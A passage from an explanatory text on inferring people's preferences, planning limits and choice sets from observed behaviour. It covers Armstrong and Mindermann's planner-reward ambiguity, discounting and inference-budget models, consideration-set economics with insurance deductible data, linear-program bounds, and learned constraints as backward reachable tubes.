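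MOCI marked water as forbidden and also gave it a negative weight for both types of walker, so their avoidance of water appears in the results as both a ban and a dislike. But once the method has banned every water tile, no permitted journey crosses water. The weight for water then has no effect on the probability of any journey, and the likelihood would be the same even if the walkers liked water.

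## Can behaviour separate a person's limits from their aims?

The methods so far assume that demonstrators pursue their goals fairly well. They may fall short of the best option by a known margin, or pick worse options less often than better ones. But real people also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things, planning only a few steps ahead and putting off what they meant to do. An observer who doesn't know how a person makes decisions has to infer from the same behaviour both what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

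### One behaviour, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour. A planner p takes any reward R and returns a policy, so a planner and a reward explain an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes, and we can also put limits into it, such as the driver's ignorance of the short road.

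Without further assumptions, every possible reward fits the behaviour, because there is a planner that would do what the person did whatever the reward. Here are five explanations for why the driver spends 22 minutes on her usual road when the short one would take 15.

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Picks the best road she knows for her goal, but has never heard of the short one | To arrive sooner |
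| Always picks the best road for her goal | To stay off the short road |
| Always picks the worst road for her goal | To use the short road |
| Takes the usual road whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
| Picks the worst road she knows for her goal, but has never heard of the short one | To arrive later |

The last explanation is the first with both parts reversed. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

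−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy and the environment, so more data would not help. Watching the driver in other towns would not help either, because the first and last explanations predict the same choice everywhere.

The observer can still predict what she will do, because all five explanations lead to the same prediction. But the right way to help her depends on which explanation is true. An assistant who believed the first would tell her about the short road, while one who believed the last would try to delay her. The result also depends on the observer knowing nothing about the planner. If the observer knows how she chooses, only some rewards fit her behaviour, as in the previous section.

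### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits does little to rule out the second, third and fourth explanations in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose a program of 1,000 symbols describes a sensible planner and reward for the driver. Adding a few symbols runs the planner on the reward, which gives her behaviour. A few more turn that behaviour into a planner that ignores its reward, and set the reward to zero. This is the fourth explanation, and the same steps can start from the shortest explanation that fits, so the fourth is never much longer than the shortest. Similar steps produce the second and third, and reversing a sensible explanation takes only two minus signs.

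A sensible explanation, however, may be much longer than the shortest one, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. People from different cultures disagree about this, and a person's view of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but they don't prove it. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations. Either way, simplicity can't be used to distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse.

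The argument assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation has a one-symbol name, but only if they already knew that explanation. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If we also count running time, the planner that ignores its reward remains about as simple. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three middle explanations but not the last, which divides its complexity in the same way as the first.

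An assumption about people can rule out explanations that simplicity can't. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and argue that people must share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. We might assume that the driver wants to arrive sooner and doesn't act against her own aims. This excludes the reversed explanation, but leaves ignorance, a ban, a broken bridge and habit as possible explanations.

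### Caring little or choosing carelessly

A milder form of the same problem appears in the exponential model of choice. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, write it with an extra number β, which measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the best option. With two actions and a reward gap of g, the share of choices that go to the better action is

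1 / (1 + exp(−βg)).

Only the product βg affects the share, so a gap of 2 with β = 1 and a gap of 20 with β = 0.1 both give 0.88. Someone who picks one of two dishes 52% of the time may barely care which they get and choose carefully (g = 0.08, β = 1), or may care a hundred times as much and choose carelessly (g = 8, β = 0.01).

For one person in one setting this is often harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which option is better. It matters when an observer compares the strength of two people's preferences or tries to infer constraints. In the two-action model, we worked out the cap from a known gap of 2 and an assumed β of 1. If β is unknown, a share of 0.75 could come from someone with β = 0.55 and no cap, or from anyone with a higher β and a cap of 0.75.

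Doubling the stakes would separate these two. When g rises from 2 to 4, the uncapped person's odds of choosing the better action rise from 3:1 to 9:1, so the share of better choices rises to 0.90. The capped person stays at 0.75. The uncapped person might also concentrate harder when more is at stake, but that would only raise the share further.

People's consistency seems to vary with the situation. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, asked 300 people to choose a path down a branching tree of treasure chests labelled with points from 1 to 9. Some labels were meaningless in one experiment, the points kept changing in another, and the computer sometimes reversed the person's choice in a third. As the game became less predictable, participants spent less time on their first choice, and their choices depended less on the labels.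 In the best-fitting models, this was due to a fall in β, with no change in how many steps ahead people looked.

The researchers set the points themselves, so they could treat the change as a change in effort. An observer who had to infer the reward and assumed a constant β would conclude that people wanted points less when the game was unpredictable. The choices can't rule out that conclusion, and the shorter thinking times are consistent with it too, since people may think less about things they care less about.

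### Small mistakes about how people choose

Participants in the same experiments favoured chests with high labels even when every label was meaningless. An observer who assumed they were calculating expected points would have to conclude that they liked high numbers for their own sake. In the models that fitted best, people instead treated the labels as reliable.

A *behavioural model* is an observer's assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study both correct and slightly wrong models. If people follow the exponential model exactly, and the observer knows how the environment works, the discount factor and β, unlimited data determine how the reward ranks every policy in that environment. If people are perfect optimisers, the data determine which policies are best, but usually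 not how the others compare.

The standard models tolerate some errors, but Skalse and Abate find that even a small error in the discount factor γ, or in the observer's assumptions about how actions lead to new states, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

A small error in the discount factor, γ, can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to, so the observer has to subtract the future part to find the immediate reward. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 100 and another to a state worth 0. If the observer's γ is too high by 0.01, they subtract 1 too much from the first action's value and nothing extra from the second's. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100, so the error can be as large as the reward itself. The mistaken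 reward still reproduces the observed choices when combined with the mistaken γ, so a good fit does not rule out this error.

Skalse and Abate also prove a stronger version of the earlier point about changed environments. After any change in how the environment works, however slight, the rewards that fitted the original behaviour can be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. In the example of the bridge and the tunnel, diverting 1% of the drivers who turned left caused an error of only 0.09 because we had chosen to add 10 at the bridge. Behaviour places no limit on this number, and if we had added 10,000, the same diversion would have made turning left look worse by 90.

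### The unused gym membership

Most behavioural models assume that people discount the future exponentially, giving a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Many experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t), describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, people change their minds as a reward gets closer. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home.

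At the start, buying a membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys one. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate call this person *naïve*, because they don't foresee the change of mind. A *sophisticated* person would foresee it and never join, and a *resolute* one would join and exercise as planned. An exponential discounter never changes their mind in this way, so an observer who assumes exponential discounting has to conclude that the naïve person doesn't mind paying for an unused membership.

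Knowing how the person discounts prevents this mistake, but it doesn't identify the reward. If we lowered the reward of both options at the gym by 30 and raised the reward of buying a membership by 15, we would predict the same choices.

| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
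| Joining and exercising, as the person values it at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising, with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −3.1 |

The naïve person behaves the same under both rewards, even with noisy choices. But someone who discounted exponentially at 0.9 should join and exercise under the first reward and never join under the second. An adviser who wanted to help the person act like a consistent planner would not know whether to recommend joining. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in nearly every environment where tasks eventually end, unless the two ways of discounting give the next step the same relative weight, and here the weights are 0.5 and 0.9.

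Limited foresight can be modelled as a form of discounting in which the next n steps count fully and later ones not at all. So even if an observer knows exactly how far ahead someone looks, the person's behaviour may not reveal what they would choose if they could look further.

### Estimating how far ahead people look

An observer can learn more by watching someone pursue the same goal in easy and hard situations. Jacob and colleagues describe a maze with two stars. An agent goes to the orange star when it is easy to find, but goes to the blue star when finding the orange one takes a harder search, even though the path to it is no longer. If the goal hasn't changed, the first choice shows that the agent prefers the orange star, and the second shows that its ability to search is limited. The exponential model can't explain the difference, because its predictions depend only on how good each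 option is, not on how hard it is to find that out.

Their own model assumes that people search for a good action step by step and can stop at any time with the best answer so far. The *inference budget* b is the number of steps before they stop. Each group of people has its own distribution of budgets, and the probability of an action is an average over them:

P(action) = Σ P(b) × P(action | reward, b).

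A computer looks for the reward and the budget distributions that make the observed actions most probable. This is practical because a 20-step search produces the answers for every smaller budget along the way.

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, on people describing colours to a partner, and on chess players. In the colour game, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the partner will understand a description. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the agent's next move, the colour the speaker meant, or the chess player's next move.

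| Task | Data | Inferred budget | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Simulated agents with budgets of 1 to 20 | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 46,994 rounds in 948 games | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | The same games | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | About 75,000 online moves | 44.17% | 43.77% |

For mazes and colours, the comparison model is exponential, with an inferred β. For chess, the comparison model always searches the same amount but varies in how much weight it gives to an initial assessment of each move.

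In the mazes, the model recovered the budgets almost perfectly, but the simulated agents chose exactly as the model assumed. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so even in this ideal case the model recovered the limits better than the aims. With real people, the gains in accuracy were tiny or absent. The chess budgets are better evidence because they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time to think, which is a limit the observer can check separately.

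The chess results depend on knowing the players' aim. Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win, so a strong player who was letting a child win might look like someone with a small budget. They also assumed that everyone searched in the same general way, and they learned how good each position was from about six million other moves before estimating any budgets.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, try to infer a reward and a planning depth together. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method trains several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, then estimates which planners best match a person in each situation. On new episodes, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8%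 of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. But a model that only imitated people's actions, with no reward or planner, did better, at 68.9% and 79.4%, so predicting well doesn't show that people planned to the inferred depths.

A more basic difficulty is that someone who looks two steps ahead with excellent intuition about the rest could act just like someone who looks ten steps ahead. Each planner adds up the reward for a few steps and then relies on a learned estimate of what comes later. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate were perfect, every depth would rank the actions in the same way. On the highway, estimates of how much people's depth changed near another car agreed poorly between training runs (0.17 to 0.28). Kim and colleagues don't treat the inferred reward as the true one, and they call the depth a proxy that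 researchers could test by putting people under time pressure.

Even a good estimate of how far someone looked ahead may not reveal how far they *can* look. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) analysed 65 people solving puzzles on their phones, in which they had to draw a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. The researchers designed 90 puzzles that required looking between one and eight gems ahead, and compared people's first attempts with planners of each depth. At every level of difficulty, the planner that most often fitted best looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. Someone who plans two gems ahead on an easy puzzle may therefore be able to plan five ahead on a harder one, so the easy puzzle gives only a lower bound on their ability.

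This result also depends on the model of mistakes. When Eluchans and colleagues allowed for random errors, a model in which people adapt how far they plan to each puzzle no longer fitted clearly better than one in which they always look eight gems ahead. People may plan only as far as they need to, or always plan far ahead and sometimes make mistakes.

An observer can learn how far ahead a person plans only where planning to different depths leads to different choices. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a model that looked one step ahead fitted people's moves slightly better than one that looked three steps ahead, but this difference largely disappeared towards the end of a game.

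### Four reasons to avoid one road

Suppose the driver wants to arrive sooner and, apart from any habits, acts sensibly on what she knows. She may avoid the short road because of a rule, because she has never heard of it, because the bridge is down, or because she has always gone the other way and no longer thinks about it. Each reason would lead to a different pattern of responses to changes in her situation.

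| Change | Rule | Ignorance | Broken bridge | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend shows her the short road on a map | No change | Takes it | No change | Probably no change |
| The council lifts the ban | Takes it | No change | No change | No change |
| The council repairs the bridge | No change | No change | Takes it | No change |
| Roadworks add an hour to her usual road | Takes it only if saving an hour is worth the penalty | No change, unless she looks for another route | No change | Probably takes it |

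The order of the changes matters. If the council announces that the short road is now open to everyone, she also learns that the road exists, so if she switches, she may have been obeying the ban or may never have heard of the road. Showing her the map first avoids this problem. Ending enforcement also differs from lifting the ban. If the police stop checking but the sign stays up, a driver who only feared the fine will switch once she hears that the checks have stopped, while one who respects the sign will not.

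A lack of response is harder to interpret than a switch, because several reasons can apply at once. If the road is both banned and impassable, neither lifting the ban nor repairing the bridge will change behaviour on its own. An observer who tries only one change at a time might wrongly dismiss both explanations.

Giving a person information can also help to reveal their aim. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and one unlikely pair of cards would beat her. She matches his bet. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If she could see that his hand was weaker, she would match the bet if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win. But we would still have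 to assume that she acts on what she wants when the choice is easy. If she wanted Bob to win but always did the opposite of what would help, she would match the bet too.

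## Can choices reveal which options a person had or considered?

A shopper leaves a supermarket without buying brand b coffee. She may have looked at it and preferred another brand, the shelf may have been empty, or she may never have noticed it. In economics, a person's *choice set* is the set of options she actually chooses among. An observer usually knows only the menu, which is everything on offer to people in her position. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021) give examples of the difference in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*. A train may have been out of service on the day a commuter drove to work, a doctor may have mentioned only some of the local hospitals to a patient, and a computer buyer cannot know every model for sale.

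Suppose 10% of shoppers buy brand b. All of them considered it, while the other 90% may have considered and rejected it or never considered it. The share who considered b is therefore between 10% and 100%. This bound is sharp, because every share in that range is compatible with the same sales. Sales data restrict the possible tastes even less. If each shopper may have considered only the brand she bought, the share who like b best could be anything from 0 to 100%. If every shopper considered every brand, that share is exactly 10%.

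Outside information can narrow these ranges. If a survey finds that only 40% of shoppers have heard of b, then at most 40% considered it, and at least a quarter of those who considered it bought it. Barseghyan and colleagues list studies that used surveys of brand awareness, records of web browsing and regular counts of the stock in vending machines. It can also help to assume that there are several brands and every shopper considered at least two. The range for b stays at 10% to 100%, but anyone who bought b must have preferred it to some other brand, so at most 90% of shoppers like b least.

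### When removing an option changes the choice

An observer can learn more by watching the same person choose from different menus. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study someone with fixed preferences who picks the best option she notices. They assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't affect which others she notices. If Γ(S) is the set of options she notices on menu S, then

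Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

They call a pattern of attention with this property an *attention filter*.

Suppose a diner orders pasta from a menu of pasta, soup and curry, but orders curry when the soup has run out. If she had not noticed the soup, its absence would not have changed her order. She must therefore have noticed it, and because she ordered pasta anyway, she prefers pasta to soup.

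Now suppose she also orders pasta when the menu is pasta and soup, and soup when it is soup and curry. Her choices from pairs of dishes form a cycle, which no fixed ranking could produce if she noticed every dish. At least two explanations fit. She may like curry best, then pasta, then soup, but overlook the curry whenever soup is on the menu. Or she may like pasta best, then soup, then curry, but overlook the pasta when curry is the only other dish. The observer can't tell whether she prefers pasta or curry, but she prefers pasta to soup in every explanation that fits. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the choices reveal nothing about her preferences beyond the comparisons found in this way and those that follow from them (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z). The choices also reveal inattention, because if she ever orders soup from a menu that includes pasta, she must have overlooked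 the pasta.

The method can show that a person prefers one product to another even when her choices seem to show the opposite. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. She likes t best, then x, then z, then y. The shop puts y and z in the first aisle whenever it has them, x and y are too bulky to share an aisle, and t goes in only if there is space left. She never buys x when y is in stock, and she buys y when the shop has only x and y, so she appears to prefer y. But when all four are in stock she buys z, when y sells out she buys x, and when z sells out as well she buys t. The first switch shows that she prefers z to y, and the second that she prefers x to z, so she must prefer x to y.

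The assumption about attention fits someone who looks only at the first page of search results, or only at the three cheapest suppliers. It fails if a customer overlooks a product on a crowded shelf but would notice it among fewer products. Removing one unnoticed product could then lead the customer to notice another, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the customer had noticed the removed product.

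Even where the assumption holds, the observer learns about unchosen options only when the choice changes. A person whose choices are perfectly consistent may notice every option or only the one she picks each time. Closing the short road would not change the driver's route, whether she had rejected that road or never heard of it.

### Independent attention

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume more and obtain exact numbers. In their model, a person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), whatever else is on the menu and whether or not she notices the other options. She picks the best option she notices, and chooses nothing if she notices none. She therefore chooses a only when she notices it and misses everything she likes better:

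P(a) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every option b on the menu that she prefers to a.

Suppose a café sells two cakes, a and b, to a regular customer. When both are on display, she buys b on 50% of visits, a on 40% and nothing on 10%. When the café has only b, she buys it on 50% of visits and otherwise buys nothing. According to the model, she leaves without a cake from the full display only if she misses both, which has probability (1 − γ(a))(1 − γ(b)) = 0.1. When b is alone, she leaves without a cake only if she misses b, so 1 − γ(b) = 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives

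1 − γ(a) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so γ(a) = 0.8.

This identifies her attention to a exactly, although the observer never saw her choose from a display of a alone. It also identifies her preference for b. Purchases of b stayed at 50% when a was removed, so she was not choosing a over b when she noticed both. If she preferred a, she would have bought a on 80% of visits to the full display and b on only 10%.

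How often she buys each cake is a poor guide to which one she prefers. If she preferred b but noticed it on only 40% of visits, and noticed a on 90%, she would buy b on 40% of visits and a on 54%.

The figure of 0.8 assumes that noticing one cake is independent of noticing the other. That assumption may fail if, for example, she is in a hurry on some days and looks at nothing, so that she tends to notice both cakes or neither. She noticed a on the 40% of visits when she bought it and missed it on the 10% when she bought nothing. On the 50% when she bought b, she may or may not have noticed a as well. Her attention to a could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, and more visits to the same two displays would not narrow that range. Without independence, the formula gives only the chance that she notices a *when she misses b*, which is 0.8 here but need not equal her overall chance of noticing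 a. The overall chance would be above 0.8 for a customer who tends to notice both cakes or neither, and below 0.8 for one who tends to notice only one. Manzini and Mariotti defend independence by citing a study of household purchases in which noticing one brand had little to do with noticing another.

If attention can vary freely with the menu, the observer learns nothing about preferences. Manzini and Mariotti prove that any ranking of the options is then consistent with any pattern of choice in which each option has some chance of being chosen.

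The model also requires data on visits when the customer buys nothing, but many records include only people who bought something. Suppose a customer who notices neither cake looks again until she notices one, and that she buys a 80% of the time and b 20%. She may prefer a and notice a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/2, or she may prefer b and notice a with probability 4/5 and b with probability 1/6. Both explanations predict the same purchases.

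Even with full records, γ(a) measures a limit on attention only by assumption. As Manzini and Mariotti point out, the same formula describes someone who notices every cake but is in the mood for each one only some of the time. No record of her choices can distinguish these two explanations, but her reaction to a mistake might. If she orders a and the café serves her b by mistake, she will be pleased if she had overlooked b and annoyed if she was not in the mood for it.

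### A minimum number of options

Barseghyan and colleagues assume much less about how choice sets arise. Their main method requires only that everyone chose from at least κ options, and it allows any relationship between what people like and which options they have. If the menu has n options, at most n − κ are missing from anyone's choice set. Even if the missing options are the person's favourites, she will pick one of her top n − κ + 1. The observer can therefore list the choices that each possible preference could produce. Molinari calls such a model *incomplete* because it allows several choices without specifying what determines which one the person makes.

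Suppose an insurer offers a policy with a low, medium or high *deductible*, the part of a claim that the customer pays. Assume that every household can choose from at least two of the three, so it picks its favourite or second favourite. Assume also that households that like the low deductible best like the high one least, and vice versa, so no household likes the medium one least. In the insurer's records, 30% of households chose the low deductible, 50% the medium and 20% the high.

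If every household had all three options, exactly 30% would like the low deductible best. If one option may be missing, the share could be zero, because the households that chose low may have wanted medium but been unable to buy it. It could be as high as 80%, because those that chose medium may all have wanted low. It can't be higher, because each household that chose the high deductible preferred it to at least one other available option.

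With more options, the observer can turn the lists of possible choices into inequalities. For every group K of options,

share who choose something in K ≤ share who have something in K among their top n − κ + 1.

The left side comes from the data, and the right side depends on the distribution of preferences. The observer keeps every distribution that satisfies all the inequalities, which must be checked for groups of options as well as single options. Suppose each person picks one of their top two out of five options. Under one distribution, options A and B are the top two for 60% of people, and nobody else has either in their top two. Then up to 60% could choose A, and up to 60% could choose B, but no more than 60% in total could choose A or B. If 40% chose A and 40% chose B, this distribution would satisfy the inequality for each option but not the one for the pair, because 80% chose A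 or B.

Barseghyan and colleagues prove that the full list of inequalities gives sharp bounds, meaning that for any distribution that satisfies every inequality, some assignment of choice sets would produce exactly the observed choices. A larger κ gives tighter bounds, and if κ is 1, the data rule out no distribution.

### Deductibles chosen by 111,890 households

The researchers applied the method to households that first bought collision cover from a large American car insurer between 1998 and 2007. Households could choose from five deductibles. About 1.1% chose $100, 15.2% chose $200, 13.7% chose $250, 65.4% chose $500 and 4.6% chose $1,000. The researchers knew the price each household faced for every deductible, and used the insurer's records to estimate its chance of making a claim, which averaged 8.8% a year. They did not know which deductibles the sales agent had mentioned or the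 household had thought about.

Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that every household had at least three of the five deductibles in its choice set, because the data ruled out a higher minimum. They also assumed that households ignore the possibility of a second claim, that every claim exceeds $1,000 and that the deductible doesn't affect the chance of a claim. In their model, households maximise expected utility, and their dislike of a given risk doesn't depend on their wealth. Risk aversion varies between households according to a flexible distribution over a fixed range, and it is unrelated to prices or to the chance of a claim.

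The table gives 95% confidence intervals for average risk aversion, expressed in dollars. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $100, and the intervals are for how much more than $100 a household with average risk aversion would pay to avoid that risk.

| Assumption about choice sets | Extra payment |
|---|---|
| At least three deductibles | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, drawn at random, unrelated to risk aversion | $115 to $117 |
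| At least three, each deductible with its own chance of inclusion, unrelated to risk aversion | $211 to $216 |

The two stronger assumptions give very narrow intervals that contradict each other. An analyst who reported only one interval would seem to know average risk aversion to within a few dollars, but nearly all of that precision would come from the assumption about choice sets. The purely random version is inconsistent with the data, because its estimates lie outside the set that the inequalities allow. Earlier studies mostly assumed that everyone considers every deductible, and they often found risk aversion that looked implausibly high. One study of Israeli car insurance implied an extra payment of $267. When choice sets are treated as unknown, the American data are compatible with much lower figures, and at least a quarter of households may have been practically indifferent to risk.

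The $200 deductible shows why limited choice sets fit these data. For every household, reducing the deductible from $250 to $200 cost the same as reducing it from $200 to $100. If a household gains by paying that amount to save $50 on a claim, it must also gain by paying it again to save another $100. A household that cares only about average costs should therefore never choose $200, and Barseghyan and colleagues find that almost the same is true at any plausible level of risk aversion. Yet more households chose $200 than chose $100 and $250 combined. The model can explain this if $100 or $250 was missing from the choice sets of the households that chose $200.

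To estimate the size of choice sets, Barseghyan and colleagues added the assumption that size is unrelated to risk aversion. Under this assumption, at least 76% of households chose from fewer than all five deductibles, and at least 11% had only three options. Some of the evidence comes from the $200 deductible. The rest includes comparisons in which households with higher premiums and a lower chance of a claim chose high deductibles less often, although they should have chosen them more often.

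These figures depend on households comparing their options correctly. Someone who chose the $200 deductible because it seemed a sensible middle figure would look the same in the data as someone who had never heard of the $100 option. Barseghyan and colleagues tested the estimate of risk aversion by adding random errors to how households valued each deductible. Errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles hardly changed the lower bound on average risk aversion. With a standard deviation of 50%, the data could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk.

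The bound of 76% also doesn't show what limited the choice sets. A sales agent may have quoted only some of the deductibles, or a household may have ruled out low deductibles because their premiums were too high and high ones because it couldn't pay $1,000 after a crash.

### Bounding a preference with a linear program

Sometimes the observer has a record of each menu, but which menu people see depends on their tastes. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, imagines a delivery app with a sushi restaurant, a pizzeria and a new, expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from. The app shows the new restaurant mainly to people who have ordered sushi before. The older sushi restaurant gets orders from 10% of users who see only the two older restaurants and 90% of those who see all three. The new restaurant has no effect on anyone's taste in this example, though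 an analyst might conclude from these figures that it makes the older sushi restaurant look more attractive.

To avoid this mistake, the analyst can ask what share of all users would choose the older sushi restaurant if everyone saw the same screen. Half of users see each screen, so they fall into four groups according to which screen they saw and what they ordered.

| Restaurants on screen | Order | Share of all users |
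|---|---|---|
| Two | Older sushi restaurant | 5% |
| Two | Pizzeria | 45% |
| Three | Older sushi restaurant | 45% |
| Three | Pizzeria | 5% |

There are six ways to rank three restaurants. With two screens, this gives twelve unknowns, which are the shares of users who have each ranking and see each screen. None of them can be negative. Each row of the table gives an equation, because the users in that row must have rankings that would lead to that order from that screen. For example, the shares of users who see two restaurants and rank the older sushi restaurant above the pizzeria must add up to 5%. A *linear program* is a standard computer method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under such conditions. The analyst runs it twice, to find the smallest and the largest possible share of users with a given preference. Every value in between is also possible.

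This example can be solved by hand. Half of all users ordered from the older sushi restaurant when they could have had pizza, and the other half did the reverse. If everyone saw only the two older restaurants, exactly 50% would choose sushi. If everyone saw all three, at least 45% would choose the older sushi restaurant, because 45% saw all three and chose it. Another 5% chose it when they saw only the older two and might have preferred the newcomer, so the share is between 45% and 50%. Wang proves that sums like these always give the sharp bounds, which is useful because ten restaurants have more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

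The reasoning holds only if users consider every restaurant on their screen. If someone ordered pizza without scrolling down to the sushi, we can't tell from the order which they prefer. Wang also proves that when menus may depend on preferences, any set of orders could have come from some population of perfectly rational people, so researchers can use the data to bound preferences but not to test whether people choose rationally.

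### Recent bounds for policy

Policy planners want to predict what people would choose, or how much they would gain, under conditions that don't yet exist. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) notes that knowing people's preferences may not be enough for this if their choice sets are unknown.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by setting the options themselves. *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf, 2026) uses a survey in which residents of the southern Appalachian Mountains chose between plans for restoring streams and forests damaged by acid rain. Each choice gives an inequality, because the chosen plan's value to the household, minus its price, must be at least as high as that of any other plan on offer. If a household chooses a plan at $40 over no plan, the plan is worth at least $40 to it, and if it turns the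 plan down at $90, the plan is worth at most $90. A linear program then finds the lowest and highest values of a new plan that are consistent with all of a household's choices. Where the choices conflict, the program allows the smallest errors that would reconcile them, and 97% of choices needed no error.

Banzhaf finds that a set of improvements is worth between $44 and $210 to the average household. A mixed logit, a standard model that assumes particular distributions for tastes and errors, gives $49, near the bottom of this range. If the improvements cost $40 per household, they would be worth the money anywhere in the range. If they cost $100, the bounds would not show whether they were worth it, but a planner using the mixed logit would reject them. The bounds assume that people prefer more money and don't object to healthier streams and forests. They also assume that respondents read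 and considered every plan they were shown.

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, combine what people do with what they say they would do. They use the answers to learn what kind of person is answering, so they don't need to assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly. Someone who reports a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it pays is different from someone who reports 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one, even if both exaggerate. The method assumes that the same hidden traits affect both the answers and the later choices, and that the answers are detailed enough to reveal those traits. Researchers can identify the effect of a change in circumstances exactly if they can link each person's answers to that person's later choice, but they can only bound it if the answers and choices come from different samples.

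A simulation of retirement shows how much each source of information contributes. The aim is to find the share of people who would retire if everyone were in a certain state of health.

| Information | Bounds on the share |
|---|---|
| Actual choices | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Actual choices, separate survey answers and gender | 0.41 to 0.74 |
| The same, with two further assumptions | 0.64 to 0.72 |

The first interval is 0.50 wide because half the people are in a different state of health, and any number of them might have retired if they had been in this one. The survey answers and gender reduce the width to 0.33. The two further assumptions reduce it the most. One is that the researchers have a variable that is related to people's hidden traits but doesn't itself affect retirement, and the other is that people who report a higher chance of retiring do retire more often, by at least a specified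 amount. All three intervals contain the simulation's true share, which is about 0.716, but the researchers built the simulation to satisfy both assumptions.

Méango and colleagues also studied 6,982 Americans aged 50 to 65 who were working or looking for work in 2016. Of these, 1,090 had estimated their chances of working two years later in different states of health. The average answer was about 86% for good health and 61% for poor health. From the answers, the researchers estimate that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates from actual behaviour were smaller, and combining the two sources gave results close to those from behaviour alone. People seem to have overestimated how much poor health would affect their work. None of these estimates shows whether those who stopped working could no longer find a job they were able to do or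 no longer wanted one.

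## Does a learned constraint mark the failure itself or the states that lead to it?

Careful drivers don't hit walls or approach them too fast to stop, so records of their driving contain neither kind of state. If an observer marks everything the drivers avoided as forbidden, the forbidden region includes both collisions and approaches too fast to stop.

In control engineering, the *failure set* contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a wall. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and every state from which failure has become unavoidable. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two, and that a common constraint-learning method recovers the tube.

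### The wall and the brakes

A car travelling at *v* m/s that brakes at *a* m/s² needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. A driver going 10 m/s must therefore stay at least 10 metres from a wall if the car brakes at 5 m/s², and at least 20 metres if it brakes at 2.5 m/s².

| Speed | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² | Stopping distance at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
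| 20 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |

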